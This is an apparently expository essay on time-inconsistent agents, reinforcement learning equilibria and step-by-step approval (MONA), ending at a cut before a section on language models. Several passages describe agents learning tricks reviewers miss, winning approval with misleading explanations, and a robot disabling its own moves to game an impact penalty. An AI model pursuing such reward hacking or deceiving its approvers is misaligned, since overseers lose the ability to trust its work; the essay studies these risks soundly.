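Even defining an equilibrium is difficult in continuous time, because changing an action at a single instant has no effect on the outcome. Under the usual definition, a plan is an equilibrium if a self's gain from deviating for a short period, divided by the length of that period, tends to zero or less as the period shrinks. Possamaï and Rossato point out that a plan can pass this test and still leave a self with a reason to deviate. A stricter definition removes that possibility, but equilibria that satisfy it do not always exist.

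### Why ordinary training loses its guarantee

Most reinforcement learning relies on *Bellman's principle*, which is that at any point reached by following an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is still optimal. This lets an algorithm solve a long problem one step at a time. The principle fails in the example with stopping, rushing and building. Self 1's best plan is to continue and then build, but building is no longer best once self 2 is in charge.

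*Policy iteration* is a standard method that uses the principle. It calculates how well the current policy does from every state, switches to any action that would do better, and repeats. In a time-consistent problem, improving a later step never makes an earlier self worse off, so each policy is at least as good as the last. But suppose the agent's current policy is to continue and then build. Switching to rushing at step 2 raises self 2's value from 6 to 9 but lowers self 1's from 9 to 5, so there is no longer a single quantity that every round increases.

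*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, by Nixie Lesmana and Chi Seng Pun, deals with both difficulties for problems with a last step. Their method first needs a way to value actions. Let Qₜ(x, a) be the value to self t of taking action a in state x and leaving the rest to the later selves' policies. Ordinarily, this is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next step. Under inconsistent preferences, the next self's value is the wrong one to add, because the next self weighs the future differently. An *extended Bellman recursion*, which Lesmana and Pun adapted from work by Björk and Murgoci, corrects for this:

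Qₜ(x, a) = Rₜ + E[Qₜ₊₁] − E[Dₜ₊₁].

Here Rₜ is the immediate reward as self t weighs it, and Dₜ₊₁ is the value self t + 1 puts on everything from step t + 1 onwards, minus the value self t puts on it. In the example, if self 2 is going to rush, continuing gives self 1 an immediate value of 2. Self 2 values what follows at 9, but self 1 values it at only 3, so D is 6 and the total is 2 + 9 − 6 = 5, as in the table.

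To find D, the algorithm has to keep separate records of how each earlier self would value later rewards. These records take extra memory because they cover every combination of the step and state from which a self judges and the step and state it judges.

### Backward policy iteration

Lesmana and Pun's algorithm, *backward policy iteration*, starts from any policy and works as follows:

1. Go to the last step. In every state, calculate the value of each action to the self at that step.
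2. If some action is strictly better than the current one, switch to it. If not, keep the current one, even if another action is equally good.
3. Move back one step and do the same, using the new policy for all later steps.
4. After reaching the first step, compare the new policy with the one before the sweep. If they differ, sweep again from the end. If they are the same, stop.

If the agent in the example starts with the policy of continuing and building, the first sweep changes step 2 from building to rushing. Continuing is then worth only 5 to self 1, so the sweep changes step 1 to stopping. The second sweep changes nothing, and the algorithm ends with the sophisticated agent's plan. Self 1's value has fallen from 9 to 8.

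The proof that the algorithm stops uses a different measure of progress. It ranks two policies by their values at the latest step where those values differ, regardless of earlier steps. Every sweep that changes the policy moves it up this ranking, so the algorithm can never return to a policy it has left. If there are finitely many policies, the algorithm must stop. It stops only when no self has a better action, so the final policy is an equilibrium.

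The rule about ties in the second instruction matters because a later self can be indifferent between two actions that make a large difference to an earlier self. If the later self kept alternating between them, the earlier self would have to keep adjusting, and the algorithm might never stop. Time-consistent problems do not have this difficulty.

The order of updating affects how many sweeps the algorithm needs. If it picks each step's best available action using the later steps' updated policies, two sweeps are enough, and the second only confirms the result. If it used their old policies instead, a problem with 100 steps might need 100 sweeps. When there are too many actions to compare, the algorithm can search near the current action, but then it guarantees only that no self gains from a small change.

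Going through every state is also impractical in most real problems. Lesmana and Pun therefore designed versions that learn from sampled episodes, and tested one of them on a simulated investor. The investor starts with a wealth of 1 and divides it between a risky asset and a safe one that pays 2% a year, changing the division at 100 points during the year. At each point, the investor wants to maximise

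E[final wealth] − 0.6 × Var[final wealth].

This criterion is inconsistent because an earlier self dislikes uncertainty about how well the investment will do by the next step. The next self already knows the result, so it ignores that uncertainty. The correction in the extended recursion is therefore 0.6 times the variance of the next self's expected final wealth.

The experiment used two markets. The risky asset gained 20% a year on average in one and lost 20% in the other, with a volatility of 30% in both. After about 2,000 of the 5,000 training rounds, the learned investment at the last decision approached the equilibrium that Björk and Murgoci had derived mathematically in both markets. The average return was about 35% in the rising market, with a standard deviation of about 50%. In the falling market, where the investor could profit by betting against the asset, the average return was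 about 45%, with a standard deviation of about 60%.

This confirms that the method can find a known equilibrium, but the problem was easy. Lesmana and Pun started the value estimates near their true values and built the structure of the market into the algorithm. The algorithm had to learn only the asset's average return and volatility, and it calculated the values for earlier steps from the values at the last step. They did not compare the result with that of a naive or committed investor.

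### Learning without a last step

Backward policy iteration needs a final step to start from. Two papers from 2026 instead study algorithms that update the policy for all times at once. Both add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for randomness, so that the policy shifts gradually between actions.

In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) show that, in continuous time, successive rounds of policy iteration differ by less and less, at an exponential rate, and approach an equilibrium. They could not show that each round improves on the last, because it may not. The algorithm does not need to start near the equilibrium. Most of their results assume a fixed end date and allow the agent's actions to affect the average direction in which the state moves but not how much it fluctuates. Their numerical examples include a retired person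 who withdraws savings over an uncertain lifetime.

Cao and Wang work in discrete time with no end date. They prove that policy iteration converges exponentially if discounting is strong enough, but they also construct an example with two states and weak discounting in which it ends up alternating between two policies, although there is only one equilibrium. Such a cycle can arise with the chore. If all selves plan to do it, each prefers to leave it to the next, so the update makes all of them wait. Each then prefers to do it, so the next update switches them all back. Under strong discounting, a self's choice depends less on what later selves do, so a change in their policy has less effect on its own.

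A smaller entropy bonus makes the policy closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but Cao and Wang's bound then guarantees convergence only with even stronger discounting. These methods also use a known model of the environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) addresses learning by trial and error in continuous time, and describes progress on finding equilibria this way as very limited.

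### Which training produces which agent

The type of agent that training produces depends on what the trainers count when they score an action and whose weights they use. In the three-step example, the difference appears at step 1.

| How the trainers score actions | Score for continuing | Score for stopping | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use self 1's weights for every step | 9 | 8 | Committed: continues, then builds |
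| Use each self's weights, and assume that later steps follow its present plan | 9 | 8 | Naive: continues, then rushes |
| Use each self's weights, and count what later steps will really do | 5 | 8 | Sophisticated: stops |

Trainers produce a committed agent by choosing the whole policy to maximise the value of the episode as the first self sees it. The trained policy follows the first self's plan even where a later self's weights would favour something else. According to Cao and Wang, earlier reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic and other non-geometric discounting mostly aim for such policies. Without Bellman's principle, these policies can be hard to compute. Lesmana and Pun also argue that an agent acting for a person should follow a plan that the person will still accept when they reconsider it, which favours the equilibrium.

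An agent is naive if it makes a new plan at every step and each time assumes it will keep to that plan. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs plan this way, using a sliding window that covers a fixed number of moves ahead. Serious trouble seems rare, and they suggest this is because few strategic games keep offering something slightly better for waiting.

To train a sophisticated agent, the score for an action has to include what actually follows from it under the current policy, using the weights of the self that takes the action. Suppose the trainers of the software agent reinforce each step by its own score plus the next step's score, both taken from real episodes. If training converges and can adjust each step independently, it should reach a policy where no small change to a step would raise that step's total, which is a local version of an intrapersonal equilibrium.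 Lesmana and Pun's learning algorithm allows this independent adjustment because it has separate policy parameters for each step. The argument is weaker for a single network that acts at every step, because a change to how it writes code may also change how it writes tests.

It is often unclear which type of agent an existing algorithm produces. One well-known design for hyperbolic discounting trains several geometric learners with different discount factors and combines their estimates. Lesmana and Pun point out that nobody has established in what sense, if any, the resulting policy is optimal. A method by Evans and colleagues starts from a committed plan and uses a heuristic to add sophisticated behaviour, but there is no proof that it reaches an equilibrium.

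One-step training requires the approver, not the agent, to predict the agent's later behaviour. A reviewer who scores the tests by how the release will go has to assume some *continuation*, the behaviour that will follow the action. If he assumes the agent will write the code he now considers best, he may, like a naive planner, approve tests that are useful only with code the agent will never write. If he correctly predicts the code, which depends partly on what he will approve at the next step, his scores lead the agent to the sophisticated choice.

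## When approving each step adds up to a coherent plan

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, makes the approver's assumption about the continuation part of each action's score. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, such as points for code that passes its tests, and rᴬ is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the rest of the episode. Because MONA uses one-step training, it can reward foresight only through rᴬ.

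The main restriction on this estimate is that it should not depend on the action's actual results. If a reviewer waited for the release before scoring the tests, the score would again reward anything that raised the users' rating, including tricks the reviewer had not noticed. In experiments with this restriction, agents trained with MONA avoided undesired two-step strategies that agents learned under ordinary training.

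### Two guarantees

Suppose a software project has two steps, design and code. The design earns no immediate reward, and the code earns the following:

| Design | Careful code | Careless code |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | ⅔ | ½ |

The numbers come from an abstract example in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025). Without approval, an agent under one-step training has no reason to prefer either design. If the approver scores each design by the best result it could lead to, the ambitious one gets 1 and the plain one gets ⅔. The agent therefore chooses the ambitious design. It then writes careful code, because that has the higher immediate reward, and earns the maximum of 1.

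Farquhar and colleagues prove that this works in general. If approval equals the expected value of continuing optimally, an agent that maximises each step's score separately follows an optimal policy. For an episode with a last step, the proof can run backwards:

1. At the last step nothing follows, so approval is zero. The agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is optimal.
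2. At the step before, each action's score is its immediate reward plus the value of finishing optimally. The agent will in fact finish optimally, so the score is exactly what the action will bring. Taking the highest score is therefore optimal too.
3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

The agent doesn't need to consider later scores at any step, because the approver has already included later rewards in the current score. The agent therefore ranks its options by the same total at every step.

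"Optimal" here means earning the most reward as the trainers defined it. In the postage example, thin tests led to a higher total score than thorough ones. An approver who estimated that total perfectly would approve the thin tests, and one-step training would reproduce the fault it was meant to prevent. MONA protects against such strategies only if the approver judges the future by what people want from the project rather than by the scores it will record.

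The other theorem assumes much less about the approver. Suppose he scores each action by what would happen if a particular *reference policy* took over afterwards. In the design example, let the reference be a programmer who always picks ambitious designs and writes careless code, earning 0. If this programmer took over after the design step, the ambitious design would earn 0 and the plain one ½, so the agent picks the plain design. At the coding step it writes careful code and earns ⅔, which is more than the programmer's 0 but less than the 1 it could have earned.

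Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with such approval does at least as well from every state as the reference policy. V(s; μ) denotes the expected reward from following the reference policy μ from state s to the end.

1. At the last step, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it does at least as well as μ.
2. At the step before, it takes the action that would be best if μ finished the job. One of its options is the action μ would take, which scores V(s; μ), so the highest score is at least that.
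3. The agent itself then finishes the job, and by the first point it does so at least as well as μ. The real result is therefore at least as good as the score.
4. Repeating the last two points covers every earlier step.

The approver's forecast wrongly assumes that the reference policy μ will take over, but the error is in a safe direction. Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with training an agent to imitate μ. Perfect imitation would only match μ, while MONA can improve on it at every step.

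If the approver instead correctly predicts the agent's own later behaviour in every state, he produces the sophisticated agent. This agent's plan is worth as much as the committed agent's when all the selves share one ranking and the episode has a last step.

### Why improvements at single steps add up

The improvement theorem compares the agent's policy with the reference but doesn't say how much better it is. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference, which researchers now call the *performance difference lemma*. It uses two quantities:

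- The *action value* Q(s, a; μ) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards.
- The *advantage* A(s, a; μ) is Q(s, a; μ) − V(s; μ), or how much better the action is than what μ would have done in the same state.

For an episode of T steps, the lemma says that

value of π − value of μ = E[A(s₁, a₁; μ) + … + A(s_T, a_T; μ)],

where the states and actions are those that arise when the agent follows its own policy π. Kakade and Langford give the version with discounting.

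We can show this by writing each expected advantage as the reward at that step, plus the value of μ from the next state, minus the value of μ from the present state. When we add up the steps, the value at each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the agent's total reward minus the value of μ from the start.

In the design example, the careless programmer's value is 0 at the start and ½ after a plain design. Choosing the plain design has an advantage of ½, and writing careful code then has an advantage of ⅔ − ½ = ⅙. The two advantages add up to ⅔, which is the agent's lead over the programmer.

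The forecast does not even have to describe a real policy. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, use a version of the lemma for any function f that assigns a forecast to each state, with a forecast of zero once the episode is over. The agent's expected total reward minus f at the start equals the expected sum, over all steps, of

reward + f(next state) − f(present state).

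A series of individually approved steps is safe, by the approver's own measure, if no action the agent takes, from any state, lowers on average the sum of the reward already earned and the forecast of future reward. The agent then earns, on average, at least the initial forecast.

### When the ranking changes

Both theorems assume that the approver ranks outcomes the same way throughout, keeps to one continuation and gives accurate scores. Their conclusions can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

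The earlier example of stopping, rushing and building shows what happens without a single ranking. Suppose the approver uses self 1's weights at step 1 and approves continuing because he expects the agent to build. At step 2 he uses self 2's weights and approves rushing instead. He scores each step correctly by his ranking at the time, but together his approvals produce the naive agent, which continues and then rushes.

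### Two half-built designs

Approval can also fail when everyone agrees about the value of every outcome. Suppose a program can follow design A or design B. Each design takes four steps to finish, and four steps remain before the release. A finished A is worth 1 and a finished B is worth 0.9. If neither is finished, a B that is at least half done can serve as a demonstration worth 0.2, and anything else is worth nothing.

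Two reviewers share the job and accept all these values. The first knows how to build A and scores each action as if all later work will go into A. The second, who takes over after two steps, knows only how to build B, so he assumes all later work will go into B.

| Step | Built so far | Reviewer assumes | Score for working on A | Score for working on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A from here on | 1 | 0 |
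| 2 | A quarter of A | A from here on | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Half of A | B from here on | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Half of A, a quarter of B | Nothing follows | 0 | 0.2 |

If the agent worked on A at step 3, A would be three-quarters built, and if the last step then went into B, nothing would be usable. Working on B at least leads to a demonstration, so the agent spends two steps on each design and finishes neither. It earns 0.2, although it would have earned 1 if the first reviewer had scored every step and 0.9 if the second had.

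Each score is accurate for the continuation the reviewer had in mind. The forecast drops from 1 before step 3 to 0.2 after it, and by Cheng and colleagues' version of the lemma, this drop of 0.8 accounts for the whole loss. The improvement theorem does not apply because the four scores are not all based on the same reference policy.

The same thing could happen with the most cautious form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which the approver predicts how he would complete the task himself and asks whether the action would help him. Two approvers with different skills would complete the task differently. A single approver could cause the same problem by changing his mind about the best method between steps.

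Changing the continuation is harmless if the approver always switches to the best one available. Cheng and colleagues study an agent that has several reference policies to learn from. They set each state's value to what the best reference policy would achieve from there, and have the agent maximise the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. They prove that this agent does at least as well as every reference policy, from every state. In the example, a reviewer who scored this way at step 3 would notice that the first reviewer's method could still finish A. He would give working on A a score of 1, and the agent would complete it.

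The switching can even be an advantage. Cheng and colleagues describe a problem in which two reference policies earn equally poor returns, but an agent that switches between them at the right moments acts optimally. But the approver has to know how well each policy would do from each state, which the second reviewer in the example did not know.

### What inaccurate scores cost

Suppose the ranking and the continuation stay fixed, but each score may differ from the true value by up to ε. First, let the true value be the immediate reward plus the value of finishing optimally. Errors can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise another action's score by at most ε, so the chosen action's true value can be at most 2ε below the best.

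To find the total cost, apply the performance difference lemma with an optimal policy as the reference. No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, and each action the agent takes has an advantage of at least −2ε. Over T steps, the agent therefore loses at most

2εT.

If the approver uses another reference policy, the same argument shows that the agent earns at least that policy's value minus 2εT. With errors of up to ε = 0.05, the agent falls short of that value by at most 0.4 over four steps. Over 100 steps the bound on the shortfall is 10, which is uninformative if the project is worth at most 1.

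The agent can lose the full amount. Suppose it faces four unrelated choices, each between a good option and a bad one worth 0.1 less. If the approver undervalues every good option by 0.05 and overvalues every bad one by 0.05, the scores tie, and an agent that always breaks ties badly loses 0.4 in total. Kakade and Langford cite a similar bound for problems with a discount factor γ. If an agent acts greedily on estimates of a policy's value that are wrong by up to ε in any state, it does worse than that policy by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 18ε.

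The approver's errors add up but don't compound, because he scores each new action in the state the agent has reached. If he wrongly approves a weak design, he can still recognise the best code for it. If he scores every design 0.3 too high, their order stays the same, so only errors in the differences between actions' scores matter.

However, the agent looks for the action with the highest score, which may be one the approver has badly overvalued. An approver who is accurate about nearly every action could still be very wrong about the one the agent finds, so the ε in the bound has to cover every action available to the agent, however strange.

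The estimates also need to be accurate in the states that the new policy visits, because the lemma averages over those states, and they may differ from the ones the reference policy usually visits. Kakade and Langford identify this mismatch as a basic difficulty in improving a policy. Their algorithm changes the policy gradually, mixing a little of the new behaviour into the old, and starts practice episodes from a broad range of states so that the estimates are accurate in more of them.

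Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval in a small grid world by adding random noise to a good approval function. A one-step agent did what they wanted more consistently when they added less noise. Random noise is probably a mild test, since a real approver's errors may be systematic.

### Advantages and action values as step rewards

Under one-step training, it makes no difference whether the approver reports an action value or an advantage. The two differ by V(s; μ), which is the same for every action in a given state, so both rank the actions in the same order. In the design example, both lead the agent to choose the plain design and earn ⅔.

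The difference matters if training adds up the scores over an episode. Jia and colleagues compare action values and advantages in this setting, using the same example and the same careless programmer as the reference.

| Path | True total | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Ambitious, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
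| Plain, careful | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 7/6 | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |
| Plain, careless | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + 0 = ½ |

An agent that maximises the sum of action values chooses the plain design with careful code, which loses ⅓ compared with the best path. The sum counts the future twice because the design's score already includes ½ for the code the programmer would write, and the code then adds its own score. Advantages avoid this because each one subtracts the value the agent could already expect.

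Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the expected sum of advantages finds the best policy with any reference policy, however bad. By the performance difference lemma, this sum is the agent's expected total reward minus the reference policy's value. That value is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. If the advantages are estimated, the guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer and as the agent becomes able to reach states that were rare in the data used to estimate them.

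One-step training has no such protection against a bad reference policy. When each step counts only its own advantage, the agent in the example chooses the plain design and never learns that the ambitious one would have been better with careful code. Summing the advantages corrects this by counting the coding step's advantage of 1 towards the choice of design. But it also makes the reward for an early action depend on that action's effect on later scores, which one-step training is meant to prevent.

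*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies advantages to mathematical reasoning, where a step is one line of a solution. The method adds advantages to the reward for a correct final answer, so it is not one-step training. It estimates each step's advantage by having another model, the reference policy, try to finish the solution before and after that step. In tests on language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using these estimates to search for solutions was over 8% more accurate than using a model that judged only complete solutions, and reinforcement learning needed one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples.

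Advantages help such a search because the search compares steps from different states. In one example, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by action values keeps the harmful step because it started from a better position.

### How much the approver has to know

An obvious objection to these theorems is that the approver must do most of the agent's planning. If he knows the value of finishing optimally from every state that the next action could lead to, he can compare the options and find the best action himself. Farquhar and colleagues call their optimality theorem an "existence proof". It shows that good enough approval can support any optimal plan, but not that anyone can provide such approval.

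The improvement theorem requires only the value of some policy that the approver can predict, such as his own way of working. It guarantees that the agent will do no worse than this reference policy, which may be far below what the agent could achieve. The agent may do better than the policy, but how much better depends on which policy is used. In the design example, the agent never attempts the ambitious design, even though it could write careful code for it, because the approver expects careless code.

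Farquhar and colleagues reply that evaluating a plan is easier than producing and carrying it out. They think the approver should often estimate how useful an action will be if the agent itself continues, without watching what it does next. A reviewer who couldn't write the code might still see that an ambitious design is sound and that the agent can probably build it. He doesn't need exact values either. The two designs' true values are 1 and ⅔, so he will rank them correctly as long as each score is off by less than ⅙.

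The agent can also explain its action before the approver scores it, which should let him approve plans he wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes the agent more likely to win approval with a misleading explanation. The approver could instead delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how the project will turn out. But traders might correctly predict a high reward that the agent will get by a trick, and the approver would then reward the trick without understanding it.

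Approval could also improve in rounds. After the first round in the design example, the agent writes careful code whichever design it chose. If the approver takes this behaviour as his reference policy, he scores the ambitious design at 1 and the plain one at ⅔, and the agent finds the best plan in the second round. With exact scores, an episode of T steps needs at most T rounds, because each round makes at least one more step optimal, starting from the last.

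However, the approver has to find out how the agent now behaves. If he does this by letting it complete each task in a simulator and scoring the result, his approval depends on outcomes again. Farquhar and colleagues note that, with a perfect simulator, the agent would have much the same incentives as under ordinary reinforcement learning. An approver who relies on his own judgement avoids this problem, but the agent improves only as far as he can recognise the improvement.

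Experiments by Setlur and colleagues support part of the reply. The researchers found that a reference policy weaker than the agent can still improve the agent substantially, while a very capable one may be less useful. A reference policy is most useful when its success depends on whether the step was good. If a model can solve the problem from almost any position, its chance of success is about the same after a helpful step as after a pointless one, such as restating the question. A very weak model is no better, because it fails either way.

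But these reference policies only had to finish each solution, and a program judged the answer by comparing it with the correct one. The results show that a step's value can be informative even when it comes from a policy less able than the agent, but not that a person could estimate that value without seeing the outcome, as MONA requires. Such an estimate is probably feasible for a choice between two software designs, but much less so for a Go move like AlphaGo's move 37.

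## When the approver's own standards shift

An approver who could judge every step's value without seeing the outcome might still lead an agent astray, because what he values can change between steps. Under one-step training the agent follows his scores, so if he abandons his plans, the agent does too.

### Three approvers and three agents

Suppose the postage program stores customers' addresses, and the agent has to encrypt them at one of its four steps. Encrypting them takes time from that step's main task, which lowers the step's score. The loss grows if the agent waits, because it then has more finished work to change. The score falls by 0.22 at the tests, 0.25 at the code, 0.27 at the documentation and 0.30 at the release. The reviewer is present-biased, with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, so he counts a loss in full at the step he is scoring and at four-fifths if it comes later.

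At each step he compares encrypting now with leaving it. The score for leaving it depends on when he thinks the encryption will happen.

| Step | Cost of encrypting now | Cost of leaving it, if he expects to keep to today's plan | Cost of leaving it, if he predicts his later approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.22 | 0.20 (at the code) | 0.24 (at the release) |
| Code | 0.25 | 0.216 (at the documentation) | 0.24 (at the release) |
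| Documentation | 0.27 | 0.24 (at the release) | 0.24 (at the release) |
| Release | 0.30 | – | – |

A reviewer who expects to keep to today's plan approves of waiting three times, and the agent encrypts the addresses at the release, at a cost of 0.30. The agent behaves as a naive agent would, although the reviewer made the mistaken forecast and the agent itself made no plan or forecast.

A reviewer who predicts his later approvals knows that he will favour waiting at both the code and documentation steps. If he postpones the job at the first step, it will therefore wait until the release, which he counts as 0.24. He prefers doing it now, which he counts as 0.22, so the agent makes the sophisticated choice.

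The reviewer could instead write his first ranking down as a rule before work begins. At that point he thinks it is best to encrypt with the code, so the rule requires that, and an automatic checker scores every step by the rule. This produces a committed agent, whose loss of 0.25 is larger than the sophisticated agent's because the rule preserves the reviewer's bias along with his plan. A rule that weighted all four steps equally would have put the encryption in the first step.

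A standard can shift even when its wording stays the same. In the written rule "Count later costs at four-fifths", "later" means something different at each step, so a checker that reapplied the rule each time would be as inconsistent as the reviewer. To produce a committed agent, the rule must assign its weights to particular steps, which keeps them proportional, as Lattimore and Hutter require.

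### The self-torturer

An approver can also go wrong without discounting anything or changing his mind. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out different settings, but he must then return the dial to where it was and either leave it there or permanently move it up by one. Each permanent move earns him $10,000.

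Quinn assumes the man cannot feel any difference between adjacent settings, so the man always prefers the higher one and its extra $10,000. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. Both preferences seem reasonable. If he acts on the first one every week, he ends up at 1,000 and wishes he had never started.

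Suppose each new feature makes a program's pages load two milliseconds more slowly. The reviewer tries the program before and after each change, notices no difference in speed, likes the feature and approves it. After 1,000 features, every page takes two seconds longer to load, and he would rather have the original program.

The man prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a loop. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this case, because rankings by total weighted reward cannot form a loop.

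He can stop early if he predicts his own later choices, at least if refusing one offer ends the offers. Suppose he will accept at most 300 further settings for the money they bring. From 700 or above, he would go all the way to 1,000. At 699 he would therefore stop, because moving up would eventually take him 301 settings further. By the same reasoning, he would also stop at 398 and at 97. Starting from 0, he moves up to 97 and stops with $970,000. He would still rather have setting 98 than 97, but he knows that from 98 he would carry on to 398. A reviewer who predicts his own later approvals would stop adding features in the same way. However, the stopping point is fairly arbitrary, because the man would stop at 197 if the dial had 100 more settings.

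Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a reason the philosopher Michael Bratman gave for keeping to such a plan. If the man drops the plan merely because he prefers the next setting, he will do the same at the setting after that and eventually regret it.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains the mistake only if the person made a plan. Another man might just intend to stop before the pain gets too bad. If he ends up at 1,000, he has clearly made a mistake, even though he hasn't broken a plan.

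Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the man can go wrong over the whole series of choices without making a mistake at any single setting. They compare a life without much pain to a vague project such as writing a good book. No particular hour of work is necessary for the book, but someone who skips every hour will not write it. Similarly, they think the man's goal permits him to turn down the money at some point, and his mistake is never doing so. White finds this account incomplete too. He proposes judging each choice by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not the man adopted one.

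Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reject Quinn's description of the case. Setting 1,000 feels different from setting 0, so at least one step between them must change how the man feels. He could detect the change by recording his discomfort many times at each setting. In their example, he feels no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11, and slight discomfort the rest of the time. He should then ask whether $10,000 is worth feeling slight discomfort an extra 1% of the time.

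In a revised version of the puzzle, the man accepts that each step may hurt slightly more but dismisses the difference as too small to matter. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify this as a known shortcut: people ignore any respect in which two options are similar and decide on the rest. This can easily make preferences circular. For example, an employer might choose between applicants on experience when their intelligence is similar, and on intelligence when it is not. The employer could then prefer each applicant in a row to the next, but the last to the first. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise such preferences once they saw the consequences.

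These replies suggest different precautions for an approver. Following Quinn, he would set a limit on loading time before the work starts. Following White, he would hold each feature to a reasonable limit even if nobody had set one. Following Voorhoeve and Binmore, he would measure the loading time instead of relying on what he notices, and at some point the next feature would no longer justify adding two milliseconds. Measuring probably deals with most cases where an instrument can detect the harm, but it helps less with qualities like readability, which reviewers judge by eye. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is the most troubling for step-by-step approval, because if no single step is a mistake, an approver has no reason to give any step a low score.

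### A comparison point that moves

A reviewer who tests each version against the previous one uses a baseline that moves with every step. Some designs for safe agents do the same deliberately. An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires, so designers have to choose a baseline for measuring that change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to undo the effects of its own work, including the useful ones. Resetting the baseline at each step avoids this. The penalty then compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that one step.

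In 2020 Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent with this penalty can have a reason to restrict its later choices. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward r when it first reaches a blue button. The penalty measures changes in how well the robot could reach a red button that it has no reason to press. If the red button is n moves away, reaching it would be worth γⁿ, so the penalty for moving from a distance of n to a distance of m is |γⁿ − γᵐ|.

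The robot starts seven moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves, passes within three moves of the red button, and ends seven moves from it. As the robot approaches the red button, the penalties for individual moves add up to γ³ − γ⁷, because the intermediate terms cancel, and the same happens as it moves away. A detour of 46 moves stays at least seven moves from the red button and goes as far as 30 moves from it.

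Suppose the robot can first disable its ability to move south for 14 turns, without using up a turn. The quickest way to the red button would then be to wait on the square above it and move south on turn 15. Disabling the move incurs a one-time penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵. After that, the robot can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because walking and standing still leave the red button the same number of turns away. The table uses illustrative values of γ = 0.8 and r = 5.

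| Option | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.839 | 0.605 | 0.234 |
| Detour | 0.0002 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Disable south, then direct route | 0.839 | 0.175 | 0.664 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.43 of reward to restrict its later self, and Armstrong treats willingness to make such a trade as the sign of time inconsistency. The restriction removes a move the robot was never going to make, and it helps only because the penalty depends on what the robot could do.

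Armstrong then traced the problem to measuring impact by the best the agent could achieve with the actions open to it, not to the resetting. A robot that is always compared with its starting position also has a reason to restrict itself, since it incurs no penalty if the red button stays exactly seven turns away. Whether this counts as inconsistency depends partly on how we describe the problem. If the state records which moves the robot has disabled, the penalty becomes an ordinary reward and the robot is time-consistent in the usual sense, but it still gains by disabling the move.

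Under one-step training, the robot would disable the move only if the approver's score for doing so included the later penalties this would avoid. An approver who looks ahead and penalises the agent for its capabilities could therefore approve restrictions that make the agent no safer.

### How people discount

The best summary of the evidence on how far human approvers depart from consistent weights is probably *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies that estimated β and δ. After correcting for selective reporting, they put β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). People were more present-biased about things they consume than about effort, and more about effort than about money.

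In the encryption example, a reviewer who expects to keep to his plan puts the job off at the first step if β is below 0.88 (0.22 divided by 0.25). He would have the agent encrypt the addresses at once if his β matched the estimate for money, but would put it off until the release if it matched the estimate for other rewards.

The size of the gap is less certain than the two intervals suggest. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates, reported in 28 articles, from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The type of reward was again the main source of variation between studies, but correcting for selective reporting weakened its effect.

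### How language models discount

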